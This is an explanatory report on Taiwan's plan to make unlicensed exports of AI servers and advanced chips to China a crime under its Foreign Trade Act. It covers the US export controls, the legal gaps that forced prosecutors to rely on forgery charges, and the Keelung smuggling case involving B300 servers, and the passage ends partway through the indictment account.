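# Taiwan's plan to make unlicensed AI server exports to China a crime: its effects on smuggling and on Taiwanese server makers

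## AI servers, Taiwan's part in making them, and the export rules in force

An AI server is a data-centre computer built around several accelerator chips, usually from the US companies Nvidia or AMD. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's accelerators, and Taiwanese companies assemble many of the servers that hold them. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful accelerators to China since 2022, but Taiwan has had no matching criminal offence. On 16 October 2026, its economy minister said that AI servers and advanced chips would go on the strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC) list, Taiwan's list of goods that need an export permit. Shipping them to China without permission would then be a crime, but he gave no start date.

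### From silicon wafer to data centre

An AI server differs from an ordinary one in its accelerators. These are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. Such multiplications make up most of the work of training or running an AI model. One widely used Nvidia layout puts eight GPUs on a single board with fast links between them. Data centre operators wire hundreds or thousands of such servers together.

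An Nvidia server starts as a design in California. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it orders its processors from TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which etches them onto silicon wafers, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC or a subcontractor then mounts each processor beside stacks of fast memory, largely from South Korea, so that data travels only millimetres. Most of this packaging also happens in Taiwan. The finished package is what people usually mean by an AI chip, and it belongs to Nvidia, which has paid TSMC for it. AMD's accelerators are made in much the same way.

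A contract manufacturer, a firm such as Foxconn or Quanta that builds to order for other companies, mounts the packages on boards. Nvidia sells the chips or the finished boards to a server maker, which is the second change of ownership. The server maker adds ordinary processors, memory, network cards, power supplies and cooling, tests the machine and fits it into a rack. Gigabyte and Asustek are two of the Taiwanese firms that do this with Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align* (2026). Super Micro Computer (Super Micro), a US server maker, also has large operations in Taiwan. Several of the same companies also assemble servers outside Taiwan, in Mexico, the United States and Southeast Asia.

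The largest cloud companies buy racks of servers directly from the manufacturer. Smaller buyers often go through a distributor or reseller, who takes ownership and resells the server, sometimes to another reseller. The final owner may not be its user, since many data centres rent out their computing capacity.

A server may change hands four or five times between the wafer and the data centre, and Nvidia is a party to only the first two sales. It does try to check where the servers go after that. According to a document from prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, quoted in AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), every Nvidia sale of high-end AI servers goes through a strict review, and company staff must visit any client buying more than eight. Even if a visit confirms that the buyer has a building with racks in it, the racks could be gone a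 month later.

### The US controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued its first rule on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. When it revised the rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS again said that China wanted advanced chips for AI models that could improve weapons and surveillance, and that the United States meant to slow that down.

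The 2022 rule caught a chip only if it crossed two lines at once, a processing score of 4,800 and a rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for exchanging data with other chips. The thinking, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* reconstructs it (CSIS is a Washington think tank), was that AI capability came from raw processing power and from the ability to network many chips together. BIS now calls the score total processing performance, or TPP, and defines it as

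TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions, and bit length is the size of the numbers it works on. The factor of 2 is there because a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. Nvidia's H200 manages about 495 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800.

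Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could avoid it by staying below either threshold. It kept the arithmetic speed and slowed the links. Its A800 and H800 chips for China exchanged data at 400 GB/s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more was controlled. Chips with lower scores could also be controlled if their performance was high for their silicon area. Nvidia then introduced the H20, whose TPP of just under 2,400 was slightly below the new thresholds. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 as well. In August it approved sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308, on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds.

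Exporting a controlled chip to China requires a licence from BIS, and for most of this period BIS reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", so applicants should expect a refusal. The requirement also covers computers that contain the chips, because exporters could otherwise avoid it by shipping the chips inside servers.

### How a US rule reaches a factory in Taiwan

The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) applies US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. It covers a server that a Taiwanese firm builds in Taiwan, from chips TSMC made there, and sells to a buyer in Shanghai, even though the server never enters the United States. In 2020, BIS extended the rule to any firm that used American technology or equipment to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. In 2022, it wrote a separate version for AI hardware.

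In BIS's published regulations, that version has a product test and a destination test, and an item must meet both to be covered. To meet the product test, the item must be on the US control list as an advanced chip or a controlled type of computer. It must also be made either directly from listed US technology or software, or in a plant where some major component is itself the product of such technology. Nvidia's designs are American, and TSMC's factories depend on American machines and software, so it is hard to see how an Nvidia or AMD accelerator could fail this test.

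The destination test is now almost always met. In 2023 it depended on lists of countries and on where the buyer had its headquarters. The current text covers items destined to "any location worldwide", and BIS kept that scope when it tightened its rules in November 2026. A seller in Taipei therefore cannot argue that goods were outside US jurisdiction because the seller believed they were going to Japan.

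An AI server bound for a Taiwanese company's data centre in Taiwan is subject to the US regulations but ordinarily needs no licence, while one bound for China does. The FDPR allows Washington to treat an unlicensed sale to China as an offence even if everyone involved is Taiwanese.

### What may lawfully go to China in late 2026

US rules on which AI chips can be sold to China have changed repeatedly. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a chip far stronger than the H20. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued by BIS, took effect on 15 January 2026. Under it, BIS reviews applications for China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit.

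The rule sets strict conditions. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must carry out tests in the United States on samples from each shipment, and the Chinese recipient must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

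The most important detail for Taiwan is that the easier review applies only to exports from the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments to China from anywhere else, even for chips below both ceilings. An H200 made in Taiwan can therefore lawfully reach a Chinese buyer through the United States, where it also incurs a 25% tariff, but a server containing the same chip would almost certainly be refused a licence if shipped directly from Taiwan to China.

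| Chip | What decides its treatment | Position for China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, AMD MI308 | Approval in August 2025, with 15% of proceeds to the US government | Sale possible under licence |
| Nvidia H200 | TPP about 15,800 | Case-by-case review, from the United States only |
| AMD MI325X | TPP about 20,900 | Case-by-case review, from the United States only |
| Nvidia B30A | Designed for China; not on the US market in January 2026 | Presumption of denial |
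| Nvidia B300 | Two processor dies; TPP well above 21,000 | Presumption of denial |

The scores for the two older Nvidia chips, the Hopper-generation H20 and H200, match those in *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a market commentary from the bank MUFG. The commentary also listed the B30A and B300, which belong to the next generation, Blackwell, as unapproved in December 2025.

US permission to sell H200 chips to China has led to relatively little trade. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Beijing then held back on imports, and the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came only in August, under Chinese import licences issued case by case. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company's US allowance was thought to be as high as 100,000 chips, most of which had to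 stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping any, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not say why shipments had stopped or for how long. The American permission had not lapsed, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) notes.

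In late 2026, a Chinese company that wants Nvidia's data-centre chips on its own premises can in principle lawfully buy a Hopper chip, but in practice it cannot currently get one from Nvidia. It has no realistic lawful way to buy a B300. The servers in Taiwan's main criminal case contain B300s, which is some reason to doubt that freer trade in H200s would have removed the demand for smuggled hardware.

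### Diversion, transshipment and end user

*Diversion* means sending controlled hardware to a buyer or country other than the one declared or licensed. The Keelung prosecutors allege that eight AI servers went from Taiwan to Japan, where some of the defendants had set up a company, and then to mainland China. This would be diversion if the export papers listed Japan as the destination.

*Transshipment* means moving goods through a third place on the way to their destination, and it can be lawful. Those eight servers passed through Hong Kong after Japan. Some 600,000 H200 chips were also in Hong Kong in November, awaiting Beijing's approval to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. A stop in Hong Kong is legal if a US licence covers the whole journey. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the licence must be in place before the goods arrive there.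 The alleged smugglers had no such licence, and each extra stop made their route harder to trace.

The *end user* is the organisation that runs the hardware, which may not be the buyer named on the invoice. Suppose a Malaysian reseller buys a rack of B300 servers and installs it in Kuala Lumpur for the local subsidiary of a Beijing company. The reseller is the buyer and the subsidiary is the end user. The sale needs a US licence even though the servers never enter China, because the requirement depends on where the parent company is headquartered. BIS had applied that principle since November 2023, but enough exporters were unsure of it that the agency restated it on 31 May 2026 in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

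### Why a sale can break US law and be no offence in Taiwan

The FDPR gives American authorities a claim over a Taiwanese sale, but Taiwanese prosecutors can charge people only under Taiwanese statutes. As of June 2026, none of those made it a crime to export AI chips to China without authorisation. Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China to align* (2026) reports that officials warned would-be sellers that they might be breaking US rules and, when they wanted to prosecute, looked for another local offence. The exception was a sale to a company on Taiwan's own entity list, its register of organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a permit. Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to the list in June 2025.

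If a trader in Taipei sells ten B300 servers without a BIS licence to a mainland company that is not on Taiwan's list, he breaks US law. He risks American penalties and the loss of his supply of American technology. If he writes "China" on the export declaration, the export alone is not a crime under Taiwanese law, according to the *Taipei Times*. If he writes "Japan" instead, he may have falsified a document, which is a crime in Taiwan. The first people Taiwan is known to have detained for alleged chip smuggling, in May 2026, faced that kind of charge.

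Exporting an AI server to China without a permit is not itself a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors have to prove that someone lied in the paperwork. That is harder than proving that the server went to China without a permit, and it helps careful smugglers, because a case can fail if the forms were accurate or the false statement was made abroad. The gap also leaves the United States to act alone against people who may never enter the country. The October plan would make the unlicensed export itself a crime.

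Taiwan's existing rules stay in force until the plan has a start date, and sellers know that those rules are due to change. BIS faced a similar timing problem in 2022 and acted quickly, later arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts and equipment. The comparison is imperfect because US law already forbids the sales that Taiwan plans to criminalise, but it roughly holds for sellers who fear a Taiwanese court more than an American one.

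### Timeline, 2026

- **May:** Taiwanese authorities seize AI servers in the Keelung case and make their first known detentions for alleged chip smuggling.
- **June:** Taiwanese investigators carry out searches in the Super Micro case.
- **16 October:** The economy minister announces the SHTC listing, with prison terms of up to five years according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.
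- **19 November:** A US rule on remote access to AI chips and on diversion through third countries takes effect, four days after BIS (2026) announced it; Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives a lawyer's summary.
- **6 December:** Taiwan's economic affairs ministry says that it is still "reviewing supporting measures" for wider chip controls, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*.

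## What the law says: existing offences and the planned change

Taiwan can carry out the October plan using an existing offence. Article 27 of the Foreign Trade Act, which governs export permits, already makes it a crime to send controlled goods to a restricted destination without permission. It does not cover AI servers sent to mainland China because the economic affairs ministry has not listed them as controlled goods and because China is not a restricted destination for most goods. The ministry has to change both before anyone can be imprisoned for shipping the servers there without permission. The minister has explicitly announced only the listing.

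### The permit duty and its penalties

Article 13 of the *Foreign Trade Act* (Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2019, official English version) requires permission to export strategic high-tech goods to any destination, though the destination affects the penalty. Exporters must also truthfully declare the intended use and the end user.

Under Article 27, sending the goods to a "restricted region" without permission carries up to five years in prison, a fine of up to NT$3 million (about US$92,500), or both. The same penalties apply to anyone who obtains Taiwanese import papers for goods and then reroutes them to such a region, or who changes the declared use or end user after import so that the goods are used to make weapons. A court can also fine the offender's employer, and the trade authority must then bar the exporter from trading for between a month and a year or cancel its registration.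 A long suspension could cost a server maker that sells mostly abroad far more than the fine, although Article 31 lets a suspended firm complete earlier orders that the authority has verified.

An unlicensed export is a crime only if the destination is restricted. For any other destination, it is an administrative matter under Article 27-2. The trade authority can fine the exporter between NT$60,000 (about US$1,850) and NT$3 million, or suspend or deregister it, but there is no prison sentence.

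### The lists of goods and places

The Act does not specify the goods or the restricted regions. The ministry does so in a notice, whose 2022 version is titled *戰略性高科技貨品種類、特定戰略性高科技貨品種類及輸出管制地區* (roughly, "categories of strategic high-tech goods and restricted export areas"). The SHTC list consists of five lists: one for dual-use goods and technology (those with both civilian and military uses), one for military goods, and one each for North Korea, Iran and Russia.

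The notice also has a catch-all clause, which requires a permit for unlisted goods that might help to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles. The ministry treats any one of a set of warning signs as enough to meet this test. The signs include a buyer who will not say who the end user is, a freight forwarder named as the final recipient, an unexplained last-minute change of address, and a customer who turns down routine installation. On a literal reading, an AI server sold in such circumstances already needs a Taiwanese permit, but an exporter who ignores the signs and ships to the mainland without one risks only an administrative penalty.

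That is because the notice lists mainland China as a restricted region, along with Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, but restricts the mainland for only 12 kinds of chipmaking equipment, such as lithography machines, etchers and ion implanters. All other strategic goods go there under the rules for unrestricted areas. This limited restriction was still in place in September 2023, when the trade authority told Taiwan's High Court (臺灣高等法院) that the mainland was restricted for "some goods". If it still applied in 2026, it would explain the lack of a criminal offence that Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China* described in the middle of that year.

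If the ministry only adds AI servers to the dual-use list, exporters would need a permit for every foreign sale, including sales to the United States, but a firm that shipped to Shanghai without one would still face only a fine or a suspension. To create the criminal liability that the minister described, the ministry must also add AI servers and chips to the mainland's entry in the notice, which now covers 12 kinds of equipment. It can make both changes in one document, so the second is a matter of drafting and hardly a political obstacle. The published text will show whether the ministry has made it.

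### Taiwan's entity list

One warning sign in the same notice is that the foreign buyer is on Taiwan's entity list. Under this clause, the listing of Huawei and SMIC in June 2025 meant that exporters needed a permit to sell either company a server, even one not on a control list. The listing did not require a permit to sell the same server to an unlisted trading company in Hangzhou. The ministry can also tell exporters about particular buyers without adding them to the public list, which is a quicker way to stop a sale it already knows about.

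*安永稅務焦點* (2026), a tax newsletter from the accounting firm EY, describes frequent revisions to the register, which added organisations in sensitive regions or with links to weapons proliferation. The ministry published another update on 9 June 2026, when it responded to press reports of stricter AI chip controls, according to TechNews' *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制，經濟部積極回應並更新實體清單* (2026). Adding names does not solve the basic problem, because smugglers can register new companies faster than officials can list them, and invoices rarely name the end user.

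Taiwan's entity list extends the permit requirement to sales to companies such as Huawei. Under the 2022 wording, however, selling them a server without a permit appears to bring administrative penalties under Article 27-2, not a prison sentence, because the mainland's limited entry applies to these sales too. Press accounts have treated such sales as the exception to Taiwan's lack of a criminal ban, which seems too strong unless the ministry has since changed the wording.

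### Why prosecutors turned to forgery

The Keelung suspects, whom prosecutors asked a court to detain on 21 May 2026, were therefore accused of forging documents, not of illegal export. The same day, the trade authority warned companies to obey both Taiwanese and foreign export rules. Tseng (2026) reported in *台人涉違法銷售輝達晶片伺服器 經部籲業者勿違規*, for the Central News Agency, that officials told exporters to declare the real use and end user and not to evade inspection with false papers, swapped goods or altered labels. They added that the United States applied its controls to non-American firms.

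Article 17 of the Foreign Trade Act forbids obtaining or using trade licences by false means, but Article 28 punishes this only with a warning, a fine or a suspension. To seek a heavier penalty, prosecutors must use other laws, such as those against forgery. A forgery charge depends more on the document than on the cargo, so a false form can lead to the same charge whether it covers one server or fifty.

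### What the minister announced

Officials had been preparing a change since at least June. The Central News Agency's *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴* (2026) reported that on 9 June the ministry said Taiwan and the United States were still discussing controls on high-end chips. On 17 June Kung Ming-hsin, the economy minister, told legislators that his ministry had started to amend the relevant law. According to TechNews' *AI 晶片輸中管制加嚴* (2026), he promised to move quickly but said the national security, science and finance authorities had to agree first.

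Kung outlined the plan to Bloomberg on 16 October, and the Liberty Times' *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026) reported his comments the same day. He said the planned offence for AI servers and advanced chips would fall under the Foreign Trade Act, but gave no start date. People familiar with the plan said the controls might cover all customers in China, whereas existing controls cover only blacklisted companies such as Huawei and SMIC.

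Tom's Hardware reported the same penalty for the planned offence that Article 27 already sets. This is good evidence that the ministry plans to extend the existing offence to new goods rather than create a new offence.

Kung did not define an "AI server" or an "advanced" chip, so it is unclear which exports the plan would cover. In June the government was reportedly considering a processing-power threshold like the American one. It could copy either the TPP of 4,800 at which US controls begin or the ceiling of 21,000 for case-by-case review. H200 chips fall between the two, so a server containing them would need a Taiwanese permit only under the lower threshold. Under the higher one, an exporter could send that server straight from Taiwan to Shanghai and break US law but no Taiwanese law, which the plan is supposed to prevent.

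After listing, the ministry could grant permits for chips that Washington allows, or it could refuse all permits, which would amount to a ban. Kung did not say which it would do.

### What Taiwan promised Washington

Kung linked the plan to the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade. Four days before his confirmation, he said that "some of our measures on controlled items will correspond to American ones" because of commitments in that agreement.

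The American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO), which handle relations between the two governments in the absence of diplomatic ties, signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in February 2026. Taiwan gained a 15% US tariff on its goods and in return accepted, among many other commitments, a section on economic and national security. In that section, it agreed to keep an effective export control system and to cooperate more closely with the United States. Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) quotes the key clause, under which Taiwan "shall promulgate additional regulatory measures" against the diversion of advanced chips and related equipment. The clause also covers machine tools and "advanced computing items", a phrase that fits AI servers.

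"Shall" makes this an obligation, and "additional" means that Taiwan's existing controls are not enough to meet it. *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026), from the Global Taiwan Institute, a Washington think tank, also says that the section goes further than Taiwan's existing export controls and investment screening. But the clause calls for regulations that prevent diversion and does not mention prison, so Taiwan could arguably have complied with tighter permits and heavier administrative fines. How closely Taiwan should copy American rules was still under negotiation in June, when Bloomberg's sources said that Taipei had agreed to "directionally follow" Washington but had not settled how far.

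In November, Chuang (2026) reported in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* that the ministry plans to align Taiwan's rules with the US Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR). This could be a modest change, such as using the same definitions of controlled chips and servers, so that an item needing a US licence also needs a Taiwanese permit. A more ambitious version would copy the FDPR's distinctive reach over goods made abroad, letting Taiwan control a server that a Taiwanese company assembles in Mexico or Malaysia. The Foreign Trade Act is poorly suited to this because its permits apply to goods that leave, enter or pass through Taiwan. A list of goods alone is unlikely to extend the Act to goods that never pass through Taiwan.

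The agreement has to go through Taiwan's parliament, the Legislative Yuan. BowerGroupAsia's *US, Taiwan Sign Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* noted that the cabinet would submit it to parliament and that Taiwan's tariff cuts for American goods would have to wait for approval. The export controls don't have to wait, because the Foreign Trade Act lets the ministry list goods on grounds of national security as well as international agreements.

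### A ministry notice or an act of parliament

Under Article 13, the economic affairs ministry, as the "competent authority", announces the categories of goods and the restricted areas without a vote in the Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament. It publishes them in the government gazette and on its website. Under Article 5, by contrast, the cabinet can approve a ban or controls on trade with a whole country or territory, but must send the measure to the Legislative Yuan for ratification within a month.

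When GIGAIPC, a subsidiary of the server maker Gigabyte, was on trial over computers meant for Iran, its lawyers argued that officials should not be able to decide by notice what people go to prison for. They cited an earlier constitutional ruling that had struck down part of Taiwan's anti-smuggling law because it let the cabinet define contraband without any stated purpose or limit. The High Court rejected the comparison on appeal. It reasoned that the Foreign Trade Act states the purpose of the controls, confines them to strategic high-tech goods and ties them to restricted areas, so people can foresee what the state may punish.

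The judges assumed that controlled goods would be weapons or have some connection with making or operating them. A defendant could therefore argue that nobody would foresee the inclusion of commercial AI servers, but that argument would probably fail. The Iranian case involved industrial panel computers, which raise much less concern than a B300 server, and the court expected the lists to follow geopolitics and international cooperation.

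The last big revision of the dual-use and military lists took 86 days. The ministry proposed it on 17 November 2025 and it took effect on 11 February 2026, according to Global Trade Alert's *Chinese Taipei* (2025). The draft added 18 items and spent 60 days on public notice, as The Mainstream's *Taipei pushes for stronger safeguards on strategic tech exports* reported. On the same timetable, a draft published in mid-December 2026 would take effect in about the second week of March 2027. The ministry might go faster under American pressure, or slower if several authorities have to agree on a threshold.

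Parliament could also amend the Foreign Trade Act itself. Legislators from the governing Democratic Progressive Party have proposed doing so to tighten controls on chips for China, and the Economics Committee held a public hearing on 2 November, as reported in the Epoch Times Taiwan's *晶片輸陸 經濟部研議加強管制* (2026). The ministry spoke in favour of amendment at the hearing, and Kung had talked in June of changing the law, so the government may want more than a notice. An amendment would be needed, for example, to allow longer sentences or to criminalise something other than moving goods, but not to create the offence that Kung described in October.

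By December the ministry had not published a draft list or a date. Its statement of 6 December cited both domestic law and the trade agreement as the basis for wider controls but gave no details, and the ministry did not answer questions from the news agency AFP, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Lin (2026) writes in *經濟部擬擴大高階晶片出口管制* that on 8 December Kung told reporters officials had tightened their work, from advance guidance to customs inspection, and would punish illegal transshipment severely, while the wider chip controls remained under study. The old law applies until a notice takes effect. It will still apply to servers that left before that date, because a later listing cannot make an earlier export a crime.

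### Four test cases

The table shows how the present law and the announced plan apply to four ways a Chinese company might get access to a Taiwanese server. It assumes that the ministry lists AI servers and also makes the mainland a restricted region for them.

| Case | Present law | Planned law | Uncertain until publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm ships a server openly to the mainland | No export crime; administrative penalty if a permit was needed | Up to five years in prison | The chip threshold; the status of Hong Kong |
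| A firm declares Japan but means the server for the mainland | Forgery charges, if the papers are false | The same crime as direct shipment, if the exporter knew | Permit exemptions for Japan; Chinese-owned users in third countries |
| A firm sells a server in Taiwan and the buyer exports it | No export crime by a seller who knew nothing | The exporting buyer is liable; the seller only if involved | Any duty to check domestic buyers |
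| A Taiwanese data centre rents computing power to a Chinese firm | No export crime | Probably still none | Whether Taiwan adopts a rule on remote access |

The plan most clearly resolves the case of direct shipment. Prosecutors would have to show that the server was on the list, that it was bound for the mainland, and that the exporter knew this and had no permit. They would not need to show that a document was false.

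The United States treats Hong Kong as part of China for export purposes, but the 2022 notice restricts only the "mainland area", and the High Court treated Hong Kong as unrestricted. Once servers are listed, selling one for use in a Hong Kong data centre would therefore require a permit, but without further change, selling it without a permit would not bring a prison sentence. If the ministry wants to match the American rules, it will have to restrict Hong Kong by name.

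Making the mainland a restricted region would also extend Taiwan's controls to some goods that merely pass through its ports on the way there. The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023) require advance permission, backed by the exporting country's approval, for specified strategic goods in transit to a restricted region. Customs could then detain a Malaysian-built server that changed ships in Kaohsiung on its way to Shanghai.

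The GIGAIPC judgment is the best guide to cases involving a false end user in a third country, because its facts are so similar. In December 2018 the company tried to ship panel computers to a customer in Isfahan. An airline refused the first consignment because of its batteries. On the second attempt, a customs officer found that the computers were on the Iran list and needed a permit, which the company did not have. The sales manager and the customer then arranged for a logistics firm in Hong Kong to receive the computers and forward them to Iran. The sales manager first had them returned to the company, explaining in a group chat that sending them straight from customs to Hong Kong and then Iran would leave a record. Customs cleared the new consignment because Hong Kong was not a restricted destination.

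The defence argued that there was no proof the computers had reached Iran. The High Court held that no such proof was needed, because the verb in Article 27, 輸往, means to send *towards* a place, and customs officers have to apply the rule before the goods leave. The court also upheld GIGAIPC's conviction, finding that the company had no effective system for training staff or checking exports.

If the same rule applied to AI servers, prosecutors in Taipei would not need evidence from a data centre in Beijing. A shipment to Tokyo would be criminal from the moment of export if the seller intended it for the mainland. Prosecutors would have to prove that intention, however, and they will not always find evidence as clear as a group chat in which a manager explains the detour. An exporter deceived by a Japanese buyer would not be guilty, and one who suspected the real destination could not be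 convicted if nobody could prove that suspicion.

The permit system may add little protection against smuggling. An applicant has to supply an end-use assurance, but the ministry's regulations allow it to come from the foreign importer, the person most likely to lie in a smuggling scheme. The official English text is awkward, but there also appears to be an exemption for exports to the United States and Japan by firms with an approved internal compliance programme, provided that the buyer is not on Taiwan's entity list. If the exemption remains, some servers could leave for Japan without an individual permit. The ministry would presumably consider this, since the Keelung servers went to Japan.

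Article 27 also does not cover servers exported to Chinese-owned users outside the restricted regions, because it applies based on where the goods are going. A Beijing company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, for example, needs an American licence because of its parent, but Malaysia is not a restricted region. The Taiwanese exporter could face an administrative penalty for lacking a permit, or charges for false papers, but not five years in prison for exporting to China. Aligning Taiwan's rules with the FDPR might change that if the ministry also adopts the American test of where the buyer has its headquarters.

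Suppose a distributor in Taipei sells ten servers to a local company, which ships them to the mainland a month later without a licence. Once servers are listed, the local company would commit the export offence. The distributor has exported nothing, so to hold it liable, prosecutors would have to show that it knowingly took part.

The regulations do apply to some goods after they enter Taiwan. If an importer brought them in under an official import certificate, Article 14 requires any resale to respect the original terms, and the seller must give the buyer those terms in writing. Changing the declared end user needs permission. But the Foreign Trade Act makes an unauthorised change criminal only if the goods are used to make weapons, and a server built in Taiwan has no import certificate. Resale within Taiwan is therefore a real weakness in the plan, and an obvious route for a smuggler who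 wants to keep the manufacturer from knowing where the servers are going. Exporters must keep their documents for five years and produce them on request, which helps investigators reconstruct a chain of sales, but only after the goods have shipped.

A company in Shenzhen can rent computing power over the internet from a server that stays in a data centre in Taiwan. The Foreign Trade Act covers the export and import of goods and "other activities related to them". A prosecutor might try to argue that this phrase includes cloud rental, but nothing has been exported, and Article 27 concerns goods that go to a restricted region. Adding servers to a list of goods does not change this. The United States brought in a rule on remote access in November 2026, so a Taiwanese listing that covers only goods would close one gap between the two systems but leave a new one. Parliament would probably have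 to act to close the new gap as well.

### Earlier checks and selective alignment

The law's weakness over domestic sales lends some support to a proposal from the Legal Bureau of the Legislative Yuan, the office that does legal research for legislators. *防戰略性高科技貨品繞道出口* (Epoch Times Taiwan, 2026) reports that in July 2026, after the Keelung seizure, the bureau recommended applying controls before the transaction. At present the state mainly checks goods when someone presents them for export. By then the seller has been paid and the papers are in order, and an officer has perhaps a few hours to work out whether a plausible-sounding Japanese company has any use for eight B300 servers. The High Court called customs the last line of defence and observed that Taiwan's power to control an export ends once the goods have cleared.

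The manufacturer or distributor is better placed to check a buyer before the sale. It can ask what the buyer does, whether the buyer has a building with enough electricity, and who is really paying. If the duty to check extended to domestic buyers, it would cover the third test case too. The drawback is that every honest customer would also have to be checked, and firms would need to know what counts as an adequate check before they could fairly be punished for a poor one. A duty on sales within Taiwan may well also need an amendment, because the statute is about foreign trade.

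In August 2026, a Taiwan-based researcher urged the government to fill gaps in Taiwan's entity list by reviewing the organisations that the United States had put on its own list before 2022. Taiwan would decide which of them to add, rather than adopting every American designation automatically (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings*, 2026).

Copying the US list automatically would be quick, give exporters one set of names to check, and stop sellers from supplying a company that was barred in the United States but not in Taiwan. But Washington adds and removes names for its own reasons, sometimes as part of a bargain with Beijing, and Taiwan would be basing its own permits and penalties on decisions it had no part in. The High Court also relied on the controls serving purposes set out in Taiwanese law. Reviewing each name fits that reasoning better, but only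 if officials keep up with the reviews. The choice may matter less for AI servers, because a listing that covered every buyer in mainland China would apply to front companies not named on the list as well as to Huawei.

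## Taiwan's criminal investigations: the Keelung seizure and the Super Micro searches

Taiwan's main criminal case over AI servers became public in May 2026 in the port city of Keelung. Prosecutors there allege that Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server seller, bought 130 Super Micro servers with Nvidia B300 chips by pretending it would install them in a data centre in Taiwan. They say it delivered 74 to buyers in China before the authorities stopped the other 56. Nine people face charges, including one Nvidia employee and two Super Micro employees. No verdict had been reported by mid-November, so nearly everything known about the scheme is still allegation. The seized servers, the court's detention orders and a few company statements are firmer evidence.

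### The seizure in May

The Coast Guard Administration photographed Super Micro servers in a Keelung warehouse on 20 May, and the picture ran with the Taipei Times' *Tech execs held in China chip smuggling case*. The next day prosecutors asked a court to detain three people. Prosecutors accused the three of making false declarations about sales of the servers in order to ship them to China, Hong Kong and Macau, according to the Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026). The court granted the request.

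Investigators had seized 50 servers, along with phones, computers, account books, luxury cars and NT$9 million (about US$280,000), according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong* (2026). The phones and account books were probably the most useful, because the later charges depend on who knew where the servers were going and who shared the money. By August prosecutors put the number of servers at 56. The first figure may have been approximate, or investigators may have found six more.

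It is less clear how the authorities discovered the scheme. In August prosecutors said that customs officers had noticed irregularities in a consignment for Japan and stopped it. The broadcaster SETN's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* instead traces the case to a drugs investigation in which the coast guard took part. Both accounts could be true if investigators on the drugs case were already watching some of the suspects when the servers reached customs. If SETN is right, luck played a large part, and the seizure is weak evidence that Taiwan's export checks can find such shipments on their own.

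### A data centre too small for the order

Besides site visits for large orders, Nvidia and Super Micro had other rules meant to prevent this kind of sale. A buyer of B300 servers had to be on Nvidia's list of approved customers, document the end user and intended use, and promise not to resell the servers.

Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the group allegedly got past these rules. Two men surnamed Chen ran Flying Tiger, one as its president and the other as the person in charge. Prosecutors say that in February 2025 the two men set out to resell AI servers for profit, having obtained a place on the whitelist by undisclosed means. According to Wang Chao-yu's *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (2026), Flying Tiger took control of a company in Japan that same month to use as a relay that would make the servers harder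 to trace. By July, Flying Tiger had a buyer and an export plan.

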